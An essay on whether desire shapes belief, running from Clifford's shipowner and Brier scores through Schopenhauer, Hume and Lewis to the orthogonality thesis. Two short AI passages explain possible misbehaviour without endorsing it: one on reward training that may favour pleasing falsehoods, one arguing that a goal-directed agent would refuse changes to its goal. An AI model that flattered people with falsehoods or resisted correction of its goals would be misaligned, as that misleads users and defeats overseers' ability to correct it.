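# Whether desire shapes what an agent knows, in people and in AI systems

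## Belief, desire and the routes from one to the other

Philosophers have long argued over whether what a person wants affects what that person believes and comes to know. The asymmetry thesis, which goes back to the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, holds that the will disturbs the intellect but not the reverse. Schopenhauer made the intellect secondary to the will in a chapter that appears in English as *On the Primacy of the Will in Self-Consciousness* (2022). Such sweeping claims are hard to test because desire can affect belief in several different ways, only some of which involve a mistake.

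### The shipowner

A man is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that she was not very well built and has often needed repairs, and people have suggested that she may not be seaworthy. He thinks of having her overhauled, which would cost a great deal. But he tells himself that she has come through many voyages and storms and will surely come through this one, that Providence will hardly fail to protect so many families, and that it is ungenerous to suspect builders and contractors. By the time she sails, he sincerely believes that she is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

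The story comes from *The Ethics of Belief*, an 1877 essay by the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford. Clifford held the owner guilty of the deaths, however sincere his belief, because he had come by it "not by honestly earning it in patient investigation, but by stifling his doubts". He then changed the ending so that the ship arrives safely and makes many more voyages. Clifford judged the owner equally guilty in this version, even though he is not found out.

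Philosophers now often describe belief using credences, which are degrees of belief written as probabilities between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) gives the example of someone with a credence of 1 that 1 + 1 = 2 and of 0.85 that it will rain tomorrow. Clifford's story has no numbers, but suppose that all the evidence his shipowner has, fairly weighed, supports a credence of 0.6 that the ship is sound.

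A second number, utility, stands for how much an agent wants an outcome. Suppose that paying for an overhaul has a utility of −20 for the owner, and losing the ship with everyone aboard has a utility of −100. Suppose also, for simplicity, that an unsound ship always sinks, a sound one never does, and an overhaul makes any ship sound. If the owner's credence that the ship is sound is 0.6, sailing without an overhaul has an expected utility of 0.4 × −100, or −40. This is worse than −20, so he ought to pay for the overhaul. At a credence of 0.9, the expected loss from sailing would fall to 10 and he ought to save his money, with the break-even point at 0.8.

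In this calculation, the owner's wishes affect only the utilities. His will, meaning his desires, aims and choices taken together, determines what he does about a 40 per cent chance of disaster, but has no effect on the 40 per cent figure. The worry is that in real agents, the utilities also influence the probabilities.

Knowledge requires more than a high credence. On the usual account, a person knows something only if it is true and the person believes it on adequate grounds. Clifford's second ending shows why philosophers require adequate grounds. The ship is sound and the owner is sure of it, yet few people would say he knew it was sound.

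### Direction of fit

Wanting the ship to be sound is no reason to think that she is. The standard explanation is that beliefs and desires both concern ways the world might be, but relate to it in opposite directions. According to PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, a belief's function is to represent accurately how things are, while a desire's function is to get the world to fit the mind. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

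The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. If the shopper's list includes butter and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and changing the list wouldn't correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. A belief is like the detective's list, and a desire is like the shopper's. Wishful thinking is holding something more probable because one wants it to be true, as if the detective copied entries from the shopper's list instead of recording what he bought.

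*Pleasure and Desire* disputes that desires have this direction. It argues that a desire represents how good or bad an option is for the creature that has it, and that this representation can be right or wrong, just as a belief can. On this view, only the intention a decision produces and the raw urge to move have the function of changing the world. If this is correct, belief and desire are more alike than the shopping lists suggest, and the asymmetry thesis has less support.

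### Grading a credence

If a credence should fit the world, we should be able to grade it by how well it fits. But it is hard to find a grading scheme that doesn't tempt people to misstate what they think. Meteorologists encountered this problem early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that a forecaster may end up "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to work out the weather.

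His remedy, in the form now usual for yes-or-no events, is a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the probability that the forecaster states and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Brier himself added up the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are twice the modern ones.) Suppose the shipowner must state a probability that his ship is sound, and that his real credence is 0.6. His expected penalty is

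0.6 × (1 − p)² + 0.4 × p² = (p − 0.6)² + 0.24.

The second form of the expression shows that his expected penalty is smallest, at 0.24, when he states 0.6. It rises to 0.33 if he states 0.9 and to 0.40 if he claims certainty.

Such a scheme is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating one's real credence gives the best expected score. It is strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that strictly proper rules encourage forecasters both to assess carefully and to be honest. Many sensible-looking schemes are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between p and y instead of the square of that distance, the owner's expected penalty would be 0.48 for stating his honest 0.6 but only 0.40 for claiming to be certain, so he would do better by exaggerating.

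The guarantee concerns expected scores, so the score from one voyage is weak evidence of whether the owner was honest. If the ship arrives, as in Clifford's second ending, an owner who stated 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01, while an honest owner who stated 0.6 gets 0.16. The guarantee also holds only if the forecast does not affect the outcome.

### Six routes from desire to belief

The easiest route to overlook is the choice of what to investigate. The owner could have had the ship surveyed, but he did not want to. His desire has then shaped what he knows, since he will send the ship out without learning something he could have learned. But it need not have made his beliefs irrational. If his credence stays at 0.6, it fits the evidence he has seen. He may be negligent, even wicked, without misjudging the odds. He misjudges them only if he fails to account for how he gathered his evidence, for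 instance if he questions only the ship's admirers and then treats their agreement as a fair sample of opinion. Clifford describes a similar case, in which agitators accuse a religious group of stealing children although they could easily have found proof of its innocence.

A shorter route would be to decide to believe. The owner would look at the same evidence, see that it supports 0.6, and make himself believe that the ship is safe by an act of will, as one can picture a pine tree on request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most contemporary authors reject such direct control over belief, while almost everyone accepts that people can influence their beliefs indirectly, through what they read, whom they spend time with and what they attend to. Clifford's owner also has to work on himself rather than simply decide. If direct control exists, whether using it involves an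 error depends on the evidence. When the evidence clearly supports 0.6, a willed 0.9 is a mistake by any standard that ties belief to evidence. But some defenders of voluntary belief point to cases where the evidence permits more than one attitude, and a person might choose among those attitudes without going wrong.

Desire may also affect how much evidence counts as enough. Most people ask whether they can take it that the ship is sound, rather than assigning a probability, and how much evidence they need before saying yes plausibly depends on what they stand to lose. With emigrants aboard, the owner needed a credence of 0.8 before sailing made sense. If the ship carried only gravel and a crew with good lifeboats, so that her loss counted as −40, a credence of 0.5 would be enough, and his 0.6 would be more than enough. His estimate of the hull's condition and the weight he gives the evidence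 are the same in both cases. It is uncontroversial that the stakes can change how much evidence is enough for action. It is disputed whether they can do the same for belief and knowledge, so that a man could know that his gravel ship is sound but not know it of an identical ship full of families. Even if they can, nobody in the example has made an error.

Clifford mostly describes a different route, the slanted weighing of evidence, which is easiest to follow in odds. Suppose the owner starts at even odds that the ship is sound, her long record of safe voyages favours soundness by three to one, and the doubts about how she was built favour unsoundness by two to one. Multiplying gives odds of 3 to 2, which is the credence of 0.6. If he dismisses the doubts as ungenerous, the odds become 3 to 1, a credence of 0.75. If he also counts the voyages and the storms she weathered as two separate records,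 when they are one, the odds become 9 to 1, a credence of 0.9. That is well past the point at which he can save his money by skipping the overhaul, yet he never decided to believe anything. Each step felt to him like a judgment about builders or storms. This route does involve error, because the cost of an overhaul is not evidence about the state of the timbers, yet it has determined how he weighs the evidence. He might still reach the truth by luck. Clifford thought the influence very hard to escape. He wrote that someone who even wishes to hold a belief cannot look into it as fairly and completely as someone in real doubt.

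A person can also end up too optimistic without weighing any single piece of evidence badly. Suppose the owner has two old ships and wants to send the better one. A full inspection of either would justify a credence of 0.6 that it is sound, but he can get only a quick survey of each, which is equally likely to come out 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. He sends whichever ship gets the higher figure. Three times in four at least one survey comes out at 0.7, so the figure for the ship he picks averages 0.65. With five ships to choose from, it averages about 0.69. His wish for a good ship affected only which estimate he used, but the highest estimate is more likely than the rest to be too high. He will therefore be too optimistic if he takes that figure at face value, but not if he knows how rough the surveys are and lowers the figure accordingly.

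Finally, some beliefs change the facts they are about. A crew that expects its ship to arrive may work the pumps for longer and so make arrival more likely, though the owner's confidence can't mend the hull. The usual example is medical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) describes a hypothetical patient who reads that people with cancer are much more likely to survive if they firmly believe that they will, and it quotes the American philosopher William James on cases "where faith in a fact can help create the fact". Suppose such patients survive 60 per cent of the time when they put their chances at 0.6, and 90 per cent of the time when they put them at 0.9. Either credence is then accurate for a patient who holds it. Because the evidence leaves both open, a patient who moves to the higher one because she wants to live has made no error. If she knows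 how the effect works, that knowledge is also a kind of evidence for her new belief.

So the statement that the will conditions knowledge can mean that people choose what to find out, that they can believe at will, that high stakes raise the standard of proof, that wishes bias the reading of evidence, that picking the best-looking option breeds overconfidence, or that some beliefs make themselves true. A person could consistently accept any one of these and deny the other five. Evidence for one does not carry over to the others either. If people put off opening a letter with their test results, that is evidence about how they inquire, but not about whether they would misread the letter once they opened it. Or suppose shipowners overrate the ships they send to sea. Their wishes may have biased how they read the evidence, or they may have overestimated the ships because they picked the ones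 that looked best. To tell these explanations apart, one could ask the owners about ships assigned to them by lot. Selection cannot inflate those estimates, but an owner with money in the ship would still have a reason to think well of it.

### Why the question arises for AI systems

None of this requires an agent with feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, the most widely held theory is that to desire tea is just to be disposed to get some, and the pleasant thoughts about tea are a side effect. The theory has rivals, but by its standard an AI system that reliably steers towards some outcome has something like a desire for it.

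Training shapes both the steering in such a system and whatever serves the system as beliefs. Developers choose an objective, a number that measures how well the system has done, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings to improve that number. Sometimes the objective is a proper scoring rule. Brier's is one, and another is the logarithmic score, a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that minimising this score is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the most popular way of fitting a probability model to data. Developers first train language models this way, to predict the next piece of a text. That stage pushes the models towards accuracy about what people have written, including people who believed what they wanted to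 be true.

Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat behaviour that was rewarded. If the reward depends on whether people like an answer, a false answer that pleases them can score higher than a true one that doesn't. Brier feared that forecasters would let the scoring system determine their forecasts, and here an algorithm searches for whatever scores well, without the conscience that might restrain a forecaster. Such training might change only what a model states, so that it gives a probability of 0.9 while some internal part of it still predicts 0.6, or it might change the prediction itself. Only the second would be a case of sincere conviction like the shipowner's.

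## The claim that the will disturbs the intellect but not the reverse

Clifford's shipowner wanted his ship to be sound and came to believe that it was. Schopenhauer thought people do this sort of thing every day, and he drew a much larger conclusion from it than Clifford did. In *The World as Will and Idea* (1909 English translation; second volume first published in 1844), he argues that the will is the real person and the intellect is only its tool.

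Schopenhauer used the word "will" to cover all wishing, hoping, fearing, loving and hating, as well as choices and aims. He believed that a will of this kind, in itself unconscious, is the inner nature of everything that exists. He considered the intellect merely a function of the brain, and *On the Primacy of the Will in Self-Consciousness* likens the brain to a parasite on the rest of the body. He supported this metaphysics with facts that he thought anyone could confirm by looking inward, including the asymmetry between will and intellect. Other examples are that thinking tires us while wanting doesn't, and that babies scream with desire before they understand anything.

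### Schopenhauer's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The intellect works correctly only while the will is silent.
2. When the will stirs, it disturbs the intellect and falsifies its results.
3. The intellect does not disturb the will in any corresponding way.
4. Therefore the will is primary and the intellect is secondary.

Some of his evidence concerns sudden emotion, which stops people from thinking. Someone terrified by a fire may run into the flames, and an angry man no longer knows what he is saying. The rest concerns slower and more lasting effects. Hope makes what we wish for seem probable and near, and fear does the same for what we dread. We see only faults in our enemies and only virtues in the people we love. Whatever suits our interest or our party strikes us as fair and reasonable, and once we have adopted a hypothesis, we spot everything that confirms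 it and miss what contradicts it. If we ask someone with a stake in the matter for advice, his will may determine the answer before he has considered the question.

Schopenhauer described a person who faces an important decision, lists all the ways it could turn out, believes the list is complete, and is then surprised by something that was not on it. He claimed that the missing outcome is almost always the unfavourable one, because the will "covered it with its hand". He also observed that when we do our accounts, we make mistakes in our own favour much more often than against ourselves, without the slightest dishonest intention.

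Francis Bacon, the English statesman and philosopher of science, had already said much of this in *New Organon* (1620), which Schopenhauer quotes in Latin. Bacon wrote that "what a man had rather were true he more readily believes", and he described several ways this happens. (Schopenhauer cites aphorism 14 of the first book, but the passage is in aphorism 49.) People reject difficult ideas because they are impatient with research, sober ones because they would have to hope for less, and unpopular ones out of deference to common opinion. Impatience ends an inquiry early, while reluctance to give up hope can bias how people weigh the evidence they already have.

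Bacon treated the will's influence as one of several defects of the understanding, and he thought the dullness and deceptions of the senses were a far greater hindrance. He did not conclude that the will is the essential part of a person. As a remedy, he advised students of nature to be suspicious of any idea that gives them particular satisfaction and to examine it with extra care. This advice would be useless if the intellect could do nothing about the will's influence.

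### How far the will disturbs the intellect

Schopenhauer's examples are plausible, but some are weaker evidence than others. The weakest is the example of the outcome missing from the list. Few people ask why they failed to foresee something good, so they are likely to remember mainly the bad surprises. Schopenhauer also mistakenly reasoned that the overlooked outcome must have been the most probable one because it happened. Improbable outcomes also happen, such as throwing a double six.

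The example of the accounts is better because it makes a prediction that one could check against the books, but it does not show that wishes affect the arithmetic. Suppose a merchant makes twenty slips, ten in his favour and ten against him. He looks twice at any entry that seems to have cost him money, so he finds eight of the slips against him but only two of those in his favour. His finished books then contain eight errors that favour him and two that do not, although he added every column with equal care. His wishes affected only where he looked for mistakes. If he had to check every entry twice, the imbalance should disappear. If it remained, that would suggest his wishes were affecting the sums themselves.

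Schopenhauer's account of hope and fear raises another difficulty. He said that people overestimate the chances of what they dread as well as of what they want, and that in melancholy people, and in those whom experience has made cautious, apprehension takes the place of hope. If hope explains every error of optimism and fear every error of pessimism, no error could count against the theory. To test it, one would have to predict which people will err in which direction, as psychologists have since tried to do in experiments.

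The premise that the intellect works correctly only while the will is silent is too strong by Schopenhauer's account. In the same chapter he says that the intellect does nothing unless the will sets it going, and that desire sharpens it. In his examples, the stupidest man becomes a keen observer when something touches his wishes, a lover never overlooks an opportunity, a miser never forgets a loss, and hunger and danger make foxes cunning. An intellect whose will was completely silent would therefore seem to have no reason to investigate anything.

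We can remove most of the conflict by distinguishing two desires that he treated as one, the desire to know the answer to a question and the desire for a particular answer. Someone thinking of buying the old ship wants to know the state of her hull, and the more money he has at stake, the more carefully he will look. The owner wants the hull to be sound, so he has a motive to misread what he finds. The buyer may come to have the same motive if he falls in love with the ship. A strong will therefore does not have to distort the intellect, and a strong wish for the truth may improve it, but wanting a particular answer puts it at risk.

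Schopenhauer believed that the intellect sometimes works without any prompting from the will. In a few exceptional people, it breaks free from the will and becomes what he called a clear mirror of the world. While this lasts, the person is no longer aware of being a particular individual with interests. Schopenhauer thought that the conceptions of genius, and every genuine work of art, come from such moments. This will-less knowing fits his claim that the intellect is at its best when the will is quiet. But if it happens at all, the will does not govern all knowledge and the intellect does not always serve the will. Schopenhauer can then say at most that the will usually conditions what people know.

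### Why disturbance does not prove primacy

Even if the will disturbs the intellect and the intellect does not disturb the will, it doesn't follow that the will is more fundamental. Noise from roadworks disturbs a person thinking in his study, and his thinking has no effect on the roadworks, but the noise is not his inner nature. Bacon also ranks the senses above the will as a disturbance to the intellect, so if disturbing the intellect were a mark of primacy, the senses would have a better claim to it by his ranking.

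Schopenhauer compared the will to the sun and the intellect to the moon, which cannot shine while the sun is up, although the moon never prevents the sun from shining. The comparison is persuasive because moonlight is reflected sunlight. But the moon's fading by day doesn't show this, since the sun also hides the stars, which don't get their light from it. Similarly, even if the will disturbs the intellect and not the reverse, that doesn't show that the intellect depends on the will.

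He had another argument, which is better but supports a weaker conclusion. If knowing and willing came from a single root, he wrote, whatever excited the will would also excite the intellect, whereas strong emotion in fact depresses it. This is some evidence that the two are distinct but no evidence about which comes first, and his own examples of desire sharpening the wits weaken the argument. He took those examples as further proof that the will is primary, arguing that it can push the intellect beyond its natural strength, as a rider spurs a horse. He therefore counted both the harm and the help that desire does to thinking as support for his view.

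### Whether the intellect disturbs the will

Thoughts seem to disturb desires all the time. Schopenhauer describes a man sitting alone who thinks of a danger and feels anxious, then imagines a happy outcome and feels light-hearted, then remembers an old insult and feels angry. He writes that "the intellect plays, and the will must dance to it". This appears to contradict his claim that the intellect does not disturb the will.

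Schopenhauer answered that the intellect influences the will only indirectly. If a man acts badly because he has misunderstood his situation, the error lies in his understanding, and his will has responded as it always would to a situation of that kind. Schopenhauer saw that irresolution looked like a counterexample, because a person who sees too many considerations on both sides may be unable to act, and his intellect seems to have stopped his will. He replied that the objects themselves hold the man back by attracting him about equally in different directions, while his intellect only makes him aware of them. He added that irresolution depends on character as much as on intelligence. In his view, dull people decide at once, on a first impression or by some simple rule. Clever people hesitate at every step if they are anxious about their own welfare but decide quickly if they have some courage,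 so he concluded that irresolute people lack courage rather than understanding.

The remarks about character are shrewd, but the reply proves too much. If things in the world act on the will through the intellect, and this doesn't count as the intellect's influence, then we should treat the will the same way. The legacy an heir hopes for is also a thing in the world. It acts on his judgment through his hopes, so we could say that the legacy is the real cause of his errors and his will merely passes on its influence. Schopenhauer needs a further reason to call one of these influences direct and the other indirect. He also conceded an exception. He thought that very high intelligence weakens a person's energy and power of action, so that in a genius "the intellect directly restricts the will".

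A better defence of the asymmetry relies on the difference in direction of fit between beliefs and desires. When hope makes the shipowner more confident that his ship is sound, he makes a mistake by the standard that applies to beliefs. When a survey tells him that the ship is rotten and he stops wanting to send it to sea, he makes no mistake. He still wants to keep his money and avoid a disaster, and he now has a better idea of how to do so. Influence runs in both directions, but changing a belief to suit a desire is typically an error, unlike changing a desire in response to a true belief.

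Even this has exceptions. Suppose a guest hears that his stew contains rat and loses his appetite. His host then convinces him it was a joke, but he still cannot bring himself to eat. A thought he no longer believes has changed what he wants, and he may well wish it hadn't. That looks very much like the intellect disturbing the will, which Schopenhauer said we could hardly conceive of.

### Whether knowledge directs the will

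Schopenhauer also made a stronger claim, that knowledge never changes the will itself. He thought teaching can change how people act by showing them more exactly what is within their reach, but cannot change what they fundamentally want. He compared believing that it can to thinking that a man's lantern makes him walk. As evidence, he described people who recognise a fault in their character, sincerely resolve to give it up, and repeatedly relapse at the first opportunity.

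Relapse is common, but it might only show that a person has conflicting desires and that one is usually stronger. Some drinkers also stop for good. Schopenhauer could say that their fundamental will never changed and that they only learned a better way to satisfy it. But if he can always say this, no one's life could be evidence against his claim.

Medieval theologians had earlier debated whether the will can act without knowledge. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican, held that it can't, because nobody can want something without some idea of it. He accepted that the will can set the intellect to work, as when we decide to think about a problem, but he held that we decide to do so only because we already see some good in it. If every thought needed an earlier decision, and every decision an earlier thought, the series would never begin, so Aquinas concluded that it begins with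 an act of the intellect.

In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas considers an argument for this position based on Augustine's remark that "the intellect flies ahead, the desire follows sluggishly or not at all". The remark seems to imply that the intellect does not move the will, since our desires would otherwise keep up with our knowledge. Aquinas replies that the intellect does move the will but does not compel it.

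Schopenhauer would have rejected the idea that willing requires knowledge, since he attributed will to newborn babies, who don't know what they will, and to plants, which don't know anything. Much of this disagreement is about the word "will". Aquinas used it to mean the desire for what reason presents as good, and he had other names for hunger and for the natural tendencies of plants, so he could accept everything Schopenhauer says about babies.

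John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan of the next generation, agreed with Aquinas that we cannot will something we have no idea of, but he gave the will more independence from the intellect. He thought that knowledge makes willing possible without settling what we will. Someone who sees that a proof is valid can't help assenting to it, but someone who sees that an action is good can still choose it, reject it or do neither. Aquinas thought that we cannot help wanting perfect happiness when we consider it, while Scotus thought that we could refrain even then.

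Aquinas's principle shows at most that a will of the kind he described cannot operate in complete ignorance, so it does not refute the claim that knowledge fails to direct the will. But Schopenhauer could not adopt Scotus's position unchanged. Scotus held that the will is free to go either way, while Schopenhauer thought that each person's character is fixed and that, given the motives before him, he can choose in only one way.

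### Spinoza and Hume

Both medieval theologians assumed that we first judge a thing to be good and then want it, or decline to. The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza reversed the order in his *Ethics* (1677). We do not want things because we judge them good, he wrote, but judge them good because we want them. If so, the judgments that seem to guide the will are its products, and Schopenhauer's claim gains support from an unlikely ally. (Spinoza did not think that will and intellect were separate powers at all.)

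Spinoza's claim that we judge things good because we want them is implausible if it covers everything we want. A patient who has never heard of a drug may come to want it because her doctor says it will cure her, so she judges it good before she wants it. Spinoza could reasonably reply that she already wanted to get well and calls the drug good because it serves that desire, but this reply restricts his claim to the things people want for their own sake. The claim also concerns only judgments about what is good. It gives no reason to think that her desires produced her belief that the drug works, which is a belief about chemistry.

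The Scottish philosopher David Hume made a similar distinction in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that reason is and ought only to be the slave of the passions, but he conceded that a passion based on a false supposition gives way without a struggle once we see that the supposition is false. A man who wants a certain fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent stops wanting it if someone convinces him that it doesn't. Likewise, if he wants to do something only because he thinks it will bring about a result he desires, he loses interest when he learns that it won't.

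New information can therefore change many of our desires, perhaps most of them. According to Hume, it does so through other desires. The man no longer wants the fruit, but he wants to taste something pleasant as much as before. On this view, reason cannot by itself give someone a desire that does not depend on any he already has. Schopenhauer's claim that knowledge never changes the will itself is plausible only if it means something like this, since he too granted that better knowledge leads people to pursue different things.

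The weakness of the position is that we have no independent way to tell which desires are fundamental. Suppose someone reads about how slaughterhouses work and gives up meat. Hume could say that she always cared about animal suffering and has learned where some of it occurs. An opponent could say that what she read made her start to care. Both descriptions fit what she did, and even she may not know which is correct.

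### Desire as belief

Some of Hume's opponents held that beliefs about what is good can produce desires without help from any earlier desire. If that were right, knowledge could direct the will. In papers published in 1988 and 1996, the American philosopher David Lewis used mathematics to try to refute one version of this view, which he called desire as belief. On this view, an agent desires something exactly as strongly as she believes it to be good. The thesis makes sense only as a claim about rational agents, because people fail to want many things that they believe to be good.

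Suppose a town is considering whether to build a harbour, and a resident has a credence of 0.6 that a harbour would be good. If desire as belief is true, and we measure desires on a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of her desire for the harbour is also 0.6. Lewis added an assumption known as Invariance, which is that learning that something is true does not change how desirable it is. If she reads that the town is definitely going to build, her desire should therefore stay at 0.6. But then, by desire as belief, her credence that the harbour would be good must also stay at 0.6. So the news that the town will build must tell her nothing about whether building is a good idea. In symbols,

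P(good) = P(good | built),

where P stands for her credence and the vertical bar means "given that".

Ordinary learning can break this equation. Suppose her credence is 0.3 that the town will build and a harbour would be good, 0.2 that it will build and a harbour would not be good, 0.3 that it won't build but a harbour would be good, and 0.2 that it won't build and a harbour would not be good. A reliable friend then tells her that the town will build, a harbour would be good, or both. This rules out only the last possibility. When she rescales the others to add up to 1, her credence that a harbour would be good rises from 0.6 to 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. But her credence that it would be good given that the town builds is still 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6, so the two sides of the equation no longer match. An agent who learns in the standard way cannot always satisfy both desire as belief and Invariance.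 Lewis kept Invariance and gave up desire as belief.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), argue that Lewis should have given up Invariance instead. Lewis was working within Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of a statement is usually understood as how much the agent would welcome learning that it is true. Suppose that getting a job is worth 100 to an applicant, that not getting it is worth 0, and that she thinks her chances are even. Her prospects are then worth 50 on average, so hearing that she has the job would be an improvement of 50. If she is already 90 per cent sure of getting it, her prospects are worth 90, so the same news would be an improvement of only 10, while hearing that she has been rejected would be a loss of 90. Once she is certain she has the job, being told so is worth nothing. The desirability of a statement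 therefore changes with its probability, contrary to Invariance, even though she prefers having the job to not having it by 100 throughout.

Lewis argued that anyone who believes in facts about goodness is committed to Invariance. He thought a complete description of a possible world would include what is good in it, so an agent's own opinions about goodness could not affect the value she gives that world. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a description would have to state whether it would be good if that very description were true. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without believing that such self-evaluating statements exist.

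They do not conclude that desire as belief is true, and they give a simpler counterexample. Ann and Bob have fallen overboard and are in equal danger of drowning. Our credence that saving Ann would be good is, say, 0.95, so desire as belief puts our desire to save her at 0.95. But we want to save both of them about twice as much as we want to save her alone. The thesis would then require a credence of about 1.9 that saving both would be good, and credences cannot exceed 1. The mistake is to treat goodness as something an outcome either has or lacks. We may be just as sure that saving Ann would be good as that saving both would, and still think that saving both would be much better.

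The British philosopher John Broome had already proposed a replacement that avoids this problem, in which the strength of a desire equals the amount of good the agent expects if the desire comes true. If she thinks an outcome is equally likely to bring 10 units of good or 20, she should desire it to degree 15. Bradley and Stefánsson show that this follows from Jeffrey's theory, but on Jeffrey's scale the value of every outcome shifts as the agent learns things. Getting the job was worth 50 to the applicant when she thought her chances were even, and it is worth 0 when she is certain of it. So "the outcomes that are good to degree 50" must refer to different outcomes as the agent's beliefs change.

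Both followers of Hume and their opponents can accept Broome's formula. Followers of Hume can say that an agent's desires determine how good each outcome is for her, while their opponents can say that goodness does not depend on what anyone wants and that rational agents desire what they believe to be good. Lewis's argument therefore does not rule out that beliefs about goodness can direct the will, but the mathematics that replaces it does not show that they do.

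Agents may also learn about their own values by reflecting on them. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that under certain conditions, an agent who is uncertain what this reflection will reveal can expect to benefit from it. In their model, reflection makes the agent's existing commitments more precise but does not add new ones.

### The orthogonality thesis

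The orthogonality thesis, from the study of AI, is the modern descendant of the claim that knowledge does not direct the will. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, for any goal that can be pursued effectively, some possible agent pursues it with great intelligence. In the strong form, such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, since the only difficulty it faces is achieving the goal.

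Yudkowsky's main argument uses a deliberately pointless goal. If aliens offered to pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. We would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce, look for plans that produced more, and remember to eat and do useful research along the way. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same factual questions, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why it should answer them less well. He connects this with Hume's observation that writers on morality move without explanation from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. We can find out whether the sun is shining without deciding whether it would be better to go outside. Similarly, the agent can learn everything about human beings, including what they value and why, without coming to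 value those things itself.

Yudkowsky argues that such an agent would not reflect on its goal and abandon it as silly. His example is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. If Gandhi knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and he can foresee what he would do after taking it. For a similar reason, an agent that wants paperclips would refuse to turn itself into one that wanted something else. This is a good argument that an intelligent agent will not deliberately abandon its final goal, but it doesn't show that the goal cannot change in some other way, such as through further training or an accident the agent failed to foresee.

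Some philosophers define intelligence or rationality so that an agent with absurd goals doesn't qualify. Yudkowsky replies that the definition would make no practical difference, since a machine that can carry out vast engineering projects is just as powerful whatever we call it. The thesis does contradict the moral view that anyone who truly understands what is right must be motivated to do it. People who hold that view must say the paperclip agent doesn't really understand morality, even if it can predict perfectly what humans will say about it.

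Yudkowsky's thesis is narrower than Schopenhauer's claim that knowledge leaves the fundamental will untouched in every actual person. Yudkowsky claims only that certain agents are possible. This allows for other agents whose goals change whenever they learn something, and for designs that suit only certain goals. He mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to adapt to care about creating diamonds in the outside world. The thesis also does not imply that the agents people actually build will keep their goals and beliefs separate. Defenders of the rival "obliqueness thesis" think the two are partly entangled in realistic agents.

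The strong form also conflicts with the other half of Schopenhauer's view, because it requires that an agent can judge its chances correctly however strongly it wants something. If every will distorted the intellect that serves it, an agent that badly wanted paperclips would tend to overestimate how many its plans would produce. It would then be worse at making them than someone who was only being paid and wanted an accurate count. Someone who thinks that people are prone to wishful thinking can still accept the strong form, as long as they attribute this fault to human minds and not to wanting as such.

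Schopenhauer's asymmetry holds up mostly as a claim about error. Beliefs and desires influence each other, and neither influence shows that the will is more fundamental. But wanting something to be true is ordinarily no evidence that it is, so an agent that becomes more confident of it because of the wish has usually made a mistake. When an agent loses a desire on learning that it rested on a mistake, the change is a correction. Nobody has shown that knowing the facts must lead every intelligent agent to want the same things for their own sake, and it remains open how often learning changes such desires in people or in AI systems.

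## How desire decides what an agent finds out

Finding things out takes time and money, and what people want determines which questions are worth the trouble. A shipowner who never has his ship surveyed may stay ignorant of its condition without misjudging the evidence he has. Two shipowners who reason equally well may know different things because one has more to lose.

### What an inspection is worth

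Suppose each owner is 60% confident that his ship is sound. A safe voyage would gain him 10, and keeping the ship in port would gain him nothing. If the ship sinks, the first owner loses 100, because he cares about the passengers. The second doesn't care about them, and his insurance covers most of the ship's value, so he loses only 5. An inspector can tell them for certain whether a ship is sound.

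| | First owner | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
| Sail without inspecting | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 |
| Stay in port | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect, then decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Value of the inspection | 6 − 0 = 6 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

The value of information is how much an agent's expected utility rises if it learns something before choosing. Without an inspection, the first owner's best option is to stay in port and the second's is to sail, so the inspection is worth 6 to the first and 2 to the second. If the inspector charges 4, only the first owner will hire him. The first owner then knows whether his ship is sound, while the second sails with his credence still at 0.6.

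Higher stakes do not always make evidence more valuable. Suppose the only inspection available is a rough survey that is right four times in five. A bad report would lower an owner's credence to about 0.27, and a good one would raise it to about 0.86. The second owner would cancel the voyage after a bad report, so the survey is worth a little to him (0.4). The first owner needs a credence of about 0.91 before he will sail, so he would stay in port whatever the result, and the survey is worth nothing to him. In this case, the careless owner has more reason to investigate.

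### Good's theorem

The rough survey was useless to the first owner, but it would not have harmed him if it had been free. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved more generally that, under certain conditions, making a free observation before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility.

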